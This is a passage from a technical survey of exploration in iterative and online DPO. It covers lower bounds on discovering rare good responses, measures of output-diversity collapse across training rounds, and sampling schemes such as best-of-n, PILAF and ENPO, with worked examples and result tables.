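| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | 134,000 |

Six rounds of one pair each are practical, but 134,000 pairs for a single prompt are far more than any recipe described so far uses. Xie and colleagues state the result only for $\beta$ below about 0.087. This excludes the common setting of 0.1, where the formula would give fewer than two rounds. But the argument depends only on the size of the rewards relative to $\beta$. With rewards of 10 and 5 instead of 1 and 1/2, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives the same 134,000 rounds, even though a judge would prefer the better response 99% of the time.

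Xie and colleagues note that online DPO fails here even though it samples on-policy, so stale data do not contribute to this failure. Offline DPO, iterative DPO with large batches and reinforcement learning against a reward model fail for the same reason.

The exponential bound comes down to counting. If the model writes a good response with probability $p$, the chance that it never appears in $n$ pairs is

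$$(1-p)^{2n} \approx e^{-2np}.$$

If the current model produces a response with probability $p$, it takes about $0.35/p$ pairs to have a 50% chance of sampling that response at least once, and about $1.5/p$ to have a 95% chance. That is 35 and 150 pairs for a response that appears once in a hundred samples, and about 350,000 and 1.5 million for one that appears once in a million. Sampling a better response once may not be enough, because with a reward gap of 1/2 it still loses 38% of its comparisons, and training on a lost comparison makes it even rarer.

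### How far the worst case reaches

The proposition establishes that a bad reference model exists, but not how often real ones are this bad. The two responses in its example also have nothing in common, so comparing the worse one with itself gives no information about the better one. Real responses share features, and a model can often improve in steps.

Suppose an excellent answer needs three independent features, each of which appears in 1% of the model's samples, so that all three occur together once in a million samples. If the judge rewards each feature separately, a few hundred pairs will probably include examples of each, and the combination becomes common once the model has learned them. If the judge rewards only the combination, as with a proof that is either valid or not, the model needs 350,000 pairs for an even chance of producing it once. The worst case therefore matters most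 when partial progress earns no reward.

The result is also compatible with the fast convergence of on-policy DPO, because the theorem establishing that convergence requires a minimum batch size. Kim and colleagues cite the two-response example as evidence that no learner sampling from the starting model can avoid this delay. They object that the example covers only the period before the good response first appears, and not how quickly the error falls afterwards, which is where online and offline training differ. Their own theorem would require an especially large batch here, because it assumes that the ideal policy's responses vary, and this ideal policy writes the same response almost every time.

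### What deliberate exploration still needs from the base model

A learner could try to avoid the problem by steering its sampling towards responses it knows little about. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that this can reduce the number of responses the judge has to score but not, in the worst case, the number the learner has to generate.

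The coverage coefficient, $C_{\text{cov}}$, is the maximum probability ratio between the ideal policy and the reference model. In the two-response example it is about $1/\varepsilon$, or 268,000 at $\beta = 0.01$, and online DPO may need about that many labels. Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss, and its guarantee on the number of labels does not depend on how well the reference model covers good responses.

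Generating the responses is another matter. Foster and colleagues consider policies with $d$ fixed features and rewards scaled so that the largest gap is 1. They prove that any algorithm must either have at least an eighth of all possible responses scored, which is hopeless for text, or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\min\!\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C_{\text{cov}}\right\}.$$

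The proof uses a problem in which only one of many responses is good. A policy almost never generates that response unless its parameters point very close to the right direction. The learner can either search over directions, which takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$, or sample from the reference model until the good response appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples. The bound holds even if the learner can sample from any policy in the family.

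Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few scored pairs and an amount of sampling that grows only polynomially with $C_{\text{cov}}$. It draws many pairs from the reference model but obtains scores only when the two responses differ in a direction that the scored pairs do not yet cover. With $d$ features, the number of new directions is limited, so the algorithm eventually stops needing scores even if sampling continues. It then estimates the reward and samples from a policy that does not use the estimate where it is too uncertain.

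The drawback is that the final policy generates responses by rejection sampling, unlike an ordinary trained network. Each response can require about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws from the reference model, most of which the algorithm rejects. Foster and colleagues prove that changing the training loss alone cannot replace this extra sampling. In the worst case, no method that explores only with policies from the trained family can both use few labels and run in polynomial time.

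They also describe a way to make exploration less demanding. If an algorithm can explore token by token, and the ideal policy has a suitable token-by-token form, then coverage of individual tokens replaces coverage of whole responses. The difference can be large. If the ideal policy makes each of 20 tokens twice as likely as the reference model does, it makes the whole response about a million times as likely.

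These theorems concern fixed features and worst cases, and Foster and colleagues cite several experiments in which pre-trained models covered useful responses reasonably well. Zhao and colleagues draw a similar distinction informally. They say that on-policy learning mostly improves behaviour the model already reaches, while responses from outside the model can introduce behaviour it would not yet produce reliably.

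In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) trained Mistral-7B on two sets of mathematics problems for up to six rounds, pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones. Accuracy with a single attempt rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and by 2 to 4 points on the harder MATH set. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 50 attempts stayed roughly flat. That share had little room to rise on GSM8K, where it was already around 97%, but it was only about 60% on MATH. Qin and colleagues conclude that training mainly re-ranks solutions the model could already write.

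### Measuring variety

Training can add to the starting model's coverage problem by making responses less varied from one round to the next. Some narrowing is intended, since an ideal policy that writes one excellent answer 96% of the time is much less varied than the model it came from. Narrowing does harm when the policy settles on ordinary answers before it has sampled the excellent one.

The toy policy with one logit per response shows how this can happen. Suppose it produces each of two ordinary responses 30% of the time and an excellent one once in a thousand samples. The judge prefers the first ordinary response to the second 65% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training on this pair raises the first response's logit by 3 and lowers the second's by 3 before it settles. The policy then produces the first response 94% of the time. The excellent response's logit doesn't change, but its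 probability drops to about one in 6,400, so a 50% chance of seeing it requires sampling about 2,200 pairs instead of 350.

Researchers measure variety in several ways:

- Distinct n-grams are the different sequences of one to five words in a set of responses, usually as a share of all such sequences. They capture variety of wording.
- Embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between responses, after a separate network has turned each response into a vector that represents its meaning.
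- The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate how many really different responses the set contains. It is 1 if all of them are the same and equals the size of the set if they have nothing in common.
- Entropy comes from the policy's own probabilities: $H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$. Its exponential is an effective number of responses. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over eight answers has an effective number of 8, and one that gives 90% to a single answer and shares the rest among the other seven has 1.7.

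Whether diversity appears to rise or fall can depend on how it is measured. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared checkpoints of Olmo 3, an openly released model family, using 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks. On story writing, one version's wording became more varied during post-training (its n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80), but its stories became more similar (their embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

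Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity across training stages rather than rounds, but their results apply to the model iterative training starts from. In the version trained on reasoning traces from two teacher models, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's embedding diversity and DPO removed another 4%. In the version trained on a broader mix of data, fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO 23%. A model can therefore lose most of its diversity before preference training starts, and the fine-tuned model normally serves as the reference.

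Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct responses, 83% of the decline in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

### Measurements across rounds

Qin and colleagues provide the most direct measurements for DPO. With their standard method, both distinct n-grams and embedding distance declined over six rounds. Generating more candidates made the decline worse, possibly because a larger pool yields more pairs and so more training of the same kind. At the best round on GSM8K, the n-gram score for correct solutions was 0.345 with 10 candidates per question and 0.309 with 50. Their setup resets the reference model after every round, which weakens the effective penalty and should speed up the narrowing. Recipes with a fixed reference may therefore lose less diversity.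 They reversed the decline by selecting varied pairs.

Variety can also disappear quickly in related kinds of self-training. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) studies a model that writes problems for a second model to solve. Nearly all of the collapse in the problem writer's variety came between the first and second iterations. The collapse showed up in entropy and the Vendi score, but a measure of overlapping wording stayed flat throughout. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that the problem writer in R-Zero, an earlier self-play method, increasingly repeated problems from previous iterations.

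A model can lose variety within a single round. In *Search-E1* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search tool by training on its own output. Between steps 60 and 100 of one round, its entropy fell from 86% to 69% of the starting level, and the number of different search paths among five attempts fell from 3.84 to 3.02. Checking variety only between rounds could miss when the decline starts.

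Training on a model's own output does not always have this effect. *Formal Disco* (2026) describes a system that generates formally verified programs and maximises the entropy of four program features, such as the size of each method. Entropy rose over five iterations, and the final programs were more varied on nearly every feature than the initial set, which stronger models had written. Variety was measured only on the features whose entropy the system maximised, so other kinds of variety may not have grown as much.

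### Smaller differences for the next round

As responses become more alike, each comparison provides less information. With a reward gap of 0.5, it takes about 67 comparisons to distinguish the better response's win rate from 50% at two standard errors. With a gap of 0.1, it takes about 1,600.

Some prompts stop producing pairs. Qin and colleagues skip a question if the sampled solutions are all correct or all incorrect. With 10 samples, a question that the model gets right 70% of the time is skipped in 3% of rounds, and a question that it gets right 90% of the time is skipped in 35%. Skipping these questions does little harm, because the model has mostly learned them. But a question that the model gets right 1% of the time is skipped in 90% of rounds, and the model would learn the most from a correct solution to that kind of question. Score-based recipes have a similar rule. *Reinforcement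 Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how developers discard pairs with equal scores in the self-rewarding method, where a model judges its own responses.

Pairs that pass these filters can still be hard to learn from. *AIPO* (2024) found that the chosen and rejected responses are much more similar when a model generates both itself, and are hard for a reward model to rank correctly. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the model's internal representations of the two responses move closer together over successive rounds of self-rewarding training. The DPO gradient shrinks towards zero as these representations converge, with Xie and colleagues' identical pairs as the extreme case.

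The two papers disagree about how near-identical pairs affect training. *AIPO* hypothesises that forcing apart two similar responses that the model already writes often can make the gradient too large, and that this leads to longer and less informative answers. The other paper derives its claim that the gradient shrinks, but its evidence that representations converge comes from a setup in which the same model writes and judges the responses, so a weak judge may be partly responsible.

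Gains tend to shrink over rounds. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), accuracy on reasoning problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% in the first round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% in the next three. The paper attributes the slowdown mainly to reusing the same prompts and does not isolate the effect of lost variety. Doubling the data in a single round gave 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds, so extra samples from the starting model helped less than samples from the updated one.

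## Choosing the two policies that write a pair

In online DPO, both responses in a pair come from the current model, but the loss does not require this. One response can come from the policy the developer wants to improve, and the other from a policy chosen only because its responses make the comparison informative. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee, and Dong and colleagues restate it as the theoretical basis for their own recipe.

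### A main policy and an exploring policy

In each round, the main policy makes the best use of the data collected so far. The algorithm fits a reward $\hat r_t$ to all past comparisons and solves the usual penalised objective as if that estimate were correct:

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r_t(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Running DPO on all past pairs approximates this step, so in practice the main policy is the current model. The exploring policy, which Xiong and colleagues call the enhancer, writes the other response. It can write bad responses without harming the result, because the algorithm always returns one of the main policies.

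To define how informative a response is, Xiong and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. A matrix then summarises what past pairs have covered:

$$\Sigma_t = \lambda I + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{\text{past pairs}} \big(\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)\big)\big(\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)\big)^\top.$$

Here $m$ is the number of pairs per round and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. If past responses often differed in some feature, the matrix has a large entry for it. Let $v_i$ be the difference between the average features of a candidate exploring policy $\pi'$ and those of the main policy on prompt $x_i$. The information gain of the candidate is

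$$\Gamma_t(\pi') = \frac{b}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sqrt{v_i^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} v_i}.$$

The factor $b$ reflects how uncertain the reward estimate is, and it shrinks as batches grow. The exploring policy is the one that maximises $\Gamma_t$ subject to

$$\frac{\beta}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi'(\cdot \mid x_i) \,\|\, \pi_t(\cdot \mid x_i)\big) \le \Gamma_t(\pi').$$

So the exploring policy can be far from the main policy only if the distance brings enough information.

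### Two features, one of them well covered

Suppose there are two features and the past data have left $\Sigma_t = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. With one pair per round and $\lambda = 1$, this would happen after 99 pairs that each differed by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. The formula now gives $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$ for a unit difference in the first feature and 1 for a unit difference in the second, so the second is ten times as informative.

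Take $b = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The rule then allows a KL divergence of up to 1 nat for a unit difference in the first feature and up to 10 nats in the second. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.)

Suppose each feature is either present or absent, and each appears in 1% of the main policy's responses. A policy that always includes a given feature, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats, from the main policy. The rule allows the exploring policy to always include the second feature, but to raise the rate of the first from 1% to only about 5%.

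The advantage shrinks as the exploring policy keeps testing the same feature, which reduces the incentive to test it again. One pair that differs in the second feature raises that feature's entry from 1 to 2, and the value of another such pair falls from 1 to 0.71. After three pairs, the value is 0.5.

### Why the limit takes this form

The limit on KL divergence looks like a rule of thumb, but it follows from the objective. Let $\hat J_t$ be the penalised objective with the estimated reward. The main policy maximises $\hat J_t$, and any other policy $\pi$ falls short of it by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$. Apply this to the ideal policy $\pi^*$, which does at least as well as $\pi_t$ under the true objective $J$:

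$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) \;\le\; \big[\hat J_t(\pi_t) - J(\pi_t)\big] - \big[\hat J_t(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*)\big].$$

The KL penalties cancel inside each bracket, leaving only the error in the estimated reward difference between the two policies. With high probability this error is at most $\Gamma_t(\pi^*)$, so the ideal policy satisfies the constraint even though it is unknown.

The same argument shows that the main policy's shortfall, $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)$, is at most $\Gamma_t(\pi^*)$. The exploring policy has the largest gain in a set that contains $\pi^*$, so its gain is also an upper bound on the shortfall. If that gain is small, the main policy already performs nearly as well as $\pi^*$, and if it is large, the new pairs add information where the estimate is weak.

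The number of large gains is also limited. With $\lambda = 1$ and feature differences of length at most 1, a new difference can have an uncertainty above 0.5 at most 45 times with two features and at most 228 times with ten.

From this, Xiong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, at least one main policy comes within about $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable $J$ after roughly $d \log d$ rounds. The total number of pairs, up to constants and logarithms, is

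$$n \approx \frac{d^2}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{B} + e^{-B}},$$

where $B$ is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector $\theta$. The developer picks the best main policy with a validation set.

With ten features, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires about 26,000 pairs in each of 36 rounds, or 930,000 in total, ignoring constant factors. The number also rises steeply with the size of the rewards, and is about 19 times larger with $B = 3$.

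This bound contains neither the coverage constant nor a factor exponential in $1/\beta$. In Xie and colleagues' two-response example, a policy that always writes the rare better response incurs a KL penalty of 1/8, whatever the value of $\beta$. If each response has its own feature and $\lambda = 1$, the rule allows such a policy in the first round as long as $b$ is above 0.09. Online DPO could need 134,000 rounds to discover that response at $\beta = 0.01$.

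However, the theorem concerns only the number of labels, and it assumes that the developer can find and sample from the exploring policy. Foster and colleagues' lower bound on the number of responses a learner must generate still applies.

Xiong and colleagues also give a simpler version for developers who already have a varied dataset. The reference model serves as the second policy, as it does in XPO, so there is no uncertainty to calculate. This choice depends on the existing data covering the difference between the ideal policy and the reference, and on the existing dataset being large enough relative to the new data. Xiong and colleagues consider this realistic, since Llama 2 started with 1.5 million public comparisons and added about 1.4 million new ones.

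### Why language models need substitutes

Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the information gain has no closed form for a neural network. The formula needs features that stay fixed while the weights on them change, but training a network also changes its features. A matrix built in the first round would therefore describe features that the model may no longer use by the third round.

A standard workaround treats the gradient with respect to each parameter as a feature. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the matrix would have 64 billion billion entries. Even with a usable matrix, the developer would still have to find the policy with the largest gain, which requires another optimisation over all possible responses in every round.

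The general guideline that remains is to make the second policy as different from the main one as possible while keeping the KL divergence moderate. Xiong and colleagues list several ways to do this with models that developers already have.

**Temperature.** According to Xiong and colleagues, Meta varied the sampling temperature of the current model for Llama 2. Suppose the model gives three next tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changes these to 79%, 17% and 4%, so the least likely token appears four times as often.

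This requires no training, but it makes unlikely tokens more common everywhere, whether or not past pairs already cover them. The divergence also accumulates with length, so the 0.06 nats per token in this example add up to 30 nats over 500 similar tokens. That is three times the divergence allowed for the most informative direction in the two-feature example, and much of it may come from incoherent text.

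Anthropic paired models from different points in training, again according to Xiong and colleagues. If training runs for two epochs, for example, one response can come from the checkpoint saved after the first epoch and the other from the checkpoint saved after the second. Both checkpoints should write fluent text, and they differ in what the second epoch changed. Comparing their responses is therefore a reasonable check on recent training, but the pairs are unlikely to include kinds of response that neither checkpoint has learned to write.

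**Best-of-n.** Here the second policy samples $n$ responses from the current model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Xiong and colleagues cite a bound on how far this takes it from the current model:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n} \,\|\, \pi_t\big) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If a share $u$ of the model's samples have a lower reward than a given response, and there are no ties, best-of-n selection multiplies the probability of that response by $n u^{n-1}$. The average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is where the bound comes from.

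The bound is 0.2 nats for $n = 2$, 1.2 for $n = 8$, 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 3.2 for $n = 64$. It does not grow with the length of the response, unlike the effect of temperature. Xiong and colleagues note that the true divergence is usually well below the bound.

But the factor $n u^{n-1}$ is never greater than $n$, so best-of-n makes better use of the answers the model already writes but hardly helps it find others. An answer that the current model writes once in a thousand samples appears at most eight times in a thousand under best-of-8. Reaching a divergence of 10 nats this way would take about 60,000 samples per prompt.

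It also selects for reward, whereas under the theory it should select for uncertainty. In the two-feature example, the reward model's weight for the first feature is estimated precisely and its weight for the second is not. If the estimated weight for the second is close to zero, the ranking will depend almost entirely on the first, and the selected response will mostly provide information that the data already contain.

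### Sampling from the estimated ideal policy

Best-of-n approximates full rejection sampling. In the full procedure, the developer accepts each candidate with probability $\exp\big((r - r_{\max})/\beta\big)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward for the prompt. The accepted responses follow the ideal policy for the estimated reward. Xiong and colleagues describe an earlier method, RSO, that runs DPO on responses sampled this way.

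The acceptance rate can be extremely low. If the typical candidate scores 1 below the best possible response and $\beta$ is 0.1, the rate is $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. With a fixed sampling budget, the accepted responses may not resemble the target distribution, and Xiong and colleagues warn that training on them can do worse than ordinary DPO.

Their remedy is to work in stages. The first stage targets the ideal policy for a large $\beta$, which is close to the reference model, and each later stage lowers $\beta$ and samples from the previous stage's policy. Eleven stages would raise the acceptance rate in this example to about 40% per stage. A fixed reward model provides the labels, so the extra stages cannot correct its errors.

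### The recipe in RLHF Workflow

Dong and colleagues combine sampling at two temperatures with best-of-n selection. They pair the best candidate with the worst, so the two policies are best-of-n and worst-of-n versions of the current model rather than the model itself. They drop identical responses, reasoning that little uncertainty remains in that direction.

The paper gives the number of candidates as 8 in one place and 16 in another, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Sampling 8 at each temperature would give 16, but the algorithm as written samples $n/2$ at each, and the description of the exploration strategy sets $n = 8$. The choice makes little difference to the KL bound, which is 1.2 nats for 8 candidates and 1.8 for 16.

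That bound compares each selected policy with the current model, so it does not limit how far the two selected policies are from each other. If no rewards tie, the divergence of best-of-n from worst-of-n is $(n-1)\big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\big)$, which is about 18 nats for $n = 8$. The theoretical guarantee is for a policy chosen to maximise information gain. Dong and colleagues state that it carries over to their version, but their version ranks responses by reward, which does not measure that gain.

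One reason to rank candidates with a reward model is that it needs only 16 scores for 16 candidates, while a pairwise judge could need up to 120 comparisons. Scores are also easy to adjust. Dong and colleagues tried subtracting 0.001 per character before ranking, to counter the reward model's bias toward long responses. The trained model's answers became about 40% shorter, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 29.1 to 22.1. Since the ranking determines both sampling policies, a small change to the reward can considerably change what the model learns.

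Writing in 2024, Dong and colleagues called rejection sampling a good heuristic and left open whether more effective ways to explore exist.

### Samplers that speed up convergence

A different approach starts from the DPO gradient to find which pairs would bring the policy to its target in the fewest steps. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) study this for a policy that stores one logit per response, like the toy policy described earlier. They measure the error on a pair as the true reward gap minus the implicit margin, $\Delta r - m_\theta$.

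Averaged over the judge's random labels, the gradient on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta r) - \sigma(m_\theta)$. Near the solution, this is approximately the error multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, $\sigma'(\Delta r)$. The slope is 0.25 for two equally good responses but only 0.045 for a reward gap of 3, so training corrects the same error more than five times as slowly on the second pair. Sampling pairs in proportion to the inverse of the slope removes the imbalance:

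$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\Delta r)} = 2 + e^{\Delta r} + e^{-\Delta r}.$$

This formula corresponds to a sampler that mixes two kinds of pairs. The constant 2 corresponds to pairs in which both responses are drawn uniformly from all responses. The two exponentials correspond to pairs in which one response is drawn with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which favours high reward, and the other with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$, which favours low reward.

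Since the true rewards are unknown, Shi and colleagues also analyse a version of the mixed sampler that uses the rewards implied by the policy, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the largest error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$ with uniform sampling. With the mixed sampler, the bound is $0.5^{2^T-1}$ using true rewards and $0.611^{2^T-1}$ using implied rewards.

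| Gradient steps | Uniform | Mixed, true rewards | Mixed, implied rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000000005 | 0.0000002 |

Uniform sampling gives linear convergence, where each step removes at least a fixed share of the error. Mixed sampling gives quadratic convergence, where each step roughly squares the error. Shi and colleagues also give an example with three responses in which uniform sampling cannot do better than a linear rate near the solution, so the advantage of mixed sampling is not just a product of loose bounds.

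These rates assume exact gradients, which would require the preference probability for every possible pair. No response is missing from the data, so the theorems do not address discovery. With noisy gradients, the quadratic rate no longer holds all the way to zero error. If the noise level $s$ is below 1/576, the mixed samplers reach an error of about $14s$ in roughly $\log(1/s)$ steps, though the version with implied rewards needs an extra rejection step to do so.

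Uniform sampling over all possible texts would produce gibberish, so the practical version replaces the uniform distribution with the current model. Some pairs contain two responses from the current model. In the others, the two sampling policies are proportional to

$$\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}.$$

The first policy exaggerates the changes that training has made to the reference model, and the second partly undoes them. Shi and colleagues approximate both policies by combining the logits of the current and reference models at each token.

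They compared this sampler with three others over three rounds of training, repeating the last two rounds with three random seeds. The table gives the share of test comparisons won against the reference model, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3% ± 0.5 | 79.0% ± 0.9 |
| Both from the current model | 78.3% ± 0.2 | 83.5% ± 0.9 |
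| Current model and reference model | 78.7% ± 0.2 | 82.1% ± 1.3 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% ± 0.8 | 84.4% ± 1.7 |

Shi and colleagues emphasise that the mixed sampler beats sampling from the reference model by 7.4 points on the first dataset and 5.4 on the second. It beats ordinary on-policy sampling by 2.4 and 0.9 points, and the 0.9-point difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and decided the test comparisons, which they acknowledge is not enough. They did not test pairing the best of n responses with the worst, although in their framework this approximates the tilted half of the mixed sampler with true rewards.

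### PILAF

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, reach nearly the same sampler by asking when a DPO step also improves the true objective. DPO minimises a prediction loss on labelled pairs. With ordinary on-policy sampling, the direction that reduces this loss fastest is not generally the one that raises $J$ fastest, again because of the sigmoid's curvature.

Their method defines two variants of the current model:

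$$\pi^+ \propto \pi_\theta \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \pi^- \propto \pi_\theta \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}.$$

With probability 1/2, both responses come from the current model. Otherwise, one comes from $\pi^+$ and the other from $\pi^-$. To generate text, Feng and colleagues apply the same idea at each token. If the current and reference models have logits $\ell_\theta$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$, $\pi^+$ has logits $(1+\beta)\ell_\theta - \beta \ell_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi^-$ has logits $(1-\beta)\ell_\theta + \beta \ell_{\text{ref}}$. The method adds no setting to tune, because $\beta$ is already the coefficient in the loss.

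The exact version of this sampler weights each prompt and chooses between the two kinds of pair with a probability that depends on the prompt. Feng and colleagues prove that it makes the DPO gradient point in the direction that increases $J$ fastest, apart from a second-order error. They also prove that, if the policy class contains the ideal policy, the shortfall in $J$ shrinks in proportion to $d/n$ as the number of labelled pairs $n$ grows, where $d$ is the number of policy parameters, whatever the reward function. The practical version drops the prompt-dependent factors, which are close to 1 when the implied rewards are small.

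At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the tilt is mild. If the current model is 20 times as likely as the reference model to generate a response, $\pi^+$ multiplies the current model's probability for that response by about 1.35 before normalisation. The corresponding factor in Shi and colleagues' practical sampler is about 4.5.

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. They tested one further round of iterative DPO and a separate online run. Within each setting, all methods started from the same partly trained policy.

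| Sampler | Iterative: reward | KL | $J$ | Online: reward | KL | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model for both | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Current and reference, modified loss | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

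PILAF has the highest reward and the highest $J$ in both settings. (One of the baseline figures seems to be wrong, since a reward of −6.42 and a KL divergence of 16.46 give a $J$ of −8.07, not −8.96. This doesn't change the ranking.) In the iterative setting, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. It also ended with a higher reward and a much lower divergence than ordinary sampling when both started from a policy that had overfitted an offline dataset.

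The best-of-8 baseline is weaker than Dong and colleagues' recipe. Feng and colleagues allowed only one comparison per prompt from the simulated labeller, so they chose the best and worst candidates with the policy's implied reward. The comparison is fair when human labels are expensive, but it does not show that PILAF would beat best-of-8 selection with a good reward model. By their count, PILAF needs the equivalent of three generations per pair on average, compared with two for ordinary sampling and eight for best-of-8.

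PILAF and the practical sampler of Shi and colleagues both depend on the ratio between the current and reference models, which is 1 for every response at the start of training. Both are therefore identical to ordinary on-policy sampling in the first round, when coverage is usually worst. Later, they favour or disfavour responses according to what the model has already learned, so they will not favour a good answer that has never appeared in a pair unless it resembles answers that have. These samplers help a model learn faster from responses it is already likely to produce, but they leave rare answers about as rare as before.

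### Training an adversarial exploring policy

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) return to the problem of discovery in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* and drop the Bradley-Terry assumption, which rules out circular preferences. Nash methods treat alignment as a game in which two policies compete for the judge's preference, each with a KL penalty for diverging from the reference model. The goal is an equilibrium policy that no other policy can beat after accounting for the penalties.

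Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) approaches this target by repeatedly improving the current policy against itself. Its sampling policy changes every round, so it might seem to explore enough on its own. Nan and colleagues prove that in the worst case it does not. For $n$ pairs per round, there is a problem on which every policy up to round $T$ stays a constant distance from equilibrium, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if

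$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)}.$$

At $\beta = 0.02$, the learner therefore has at least a 50% chance of making no real progress in the first 33,500 pairs. Xie and colleagues found a similar failure in online DPO, but exploration is harder in a game. The learner needs data on any opponent that could beat its policy, and that opponent may write responses the learner has never sampled.

Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) adds an exploring policy that looks for such gaps. Let $g_\pi(y) = \log\big(\pi_t(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)\big)$ measure how much the current policy and some alternative policy $\pi$ disagree about a response. In simplified form, the exploring policy $\tilde\pi$ solves

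$$\max_{\tilde\pi,\,\pi}\; \frac{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{t-1}}[g_\pi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \tilde\pi}[g_\pi(y')]\Big)^2}{\lambda + \sum_{\text{past pairs}} \big(g_\pi(y_1) - g_\pi(y_2)\big)^2}.$$

The denominator is small when the alternative policy agrees with the current one on past pairs, and the numerator is large when they disagree on the exploring policy's responses. The exploring policy therefore samples responses on which two policies that fit the old data equally well would make different predictions. The next batch pairs the exploring policy's responses with responses from an earlier version of the main policy.

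ENPO's measure is close to the information gain of Xiong and colleagues. With fixed features, $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$ equals the largest value of $(u^\top v)^2 / (u^\top \Sigma u)$ over all directions $u$. In the two-feature example, this value is 1 for the second feature and 1/100 for the first, the squares of the earlier values. ENPO compares policies directly, so it needs no feature map, but searching over pairs of policies still takes too much computation for a language model.

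ENPO also adds a term to the main policy's loss that raises the probability of the policy's own recent responses. This keeps consecutive policies close together, so that exploration does not destabilise training.

With these changes, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by a measure of how hard the problem is to explore, and the exponential factor in $1/\beta$ disappears. Round $t$ still needs on the order of $t^3$ labels, or about a thousand in round 10 and a million in round 100. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimise this number. They also describe a variant whose total shortfall grows only as $\log T$, but it requires exact solutions to games between policies.

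For language models, they replace the search for the exploring policy with a surrogate that is easier to compute, in a version called Direct ENPO (DENPO). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts and tried increasingly large update steps for both methods. The table shows averages over three training runs. The win rate is length-controlled and measured on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

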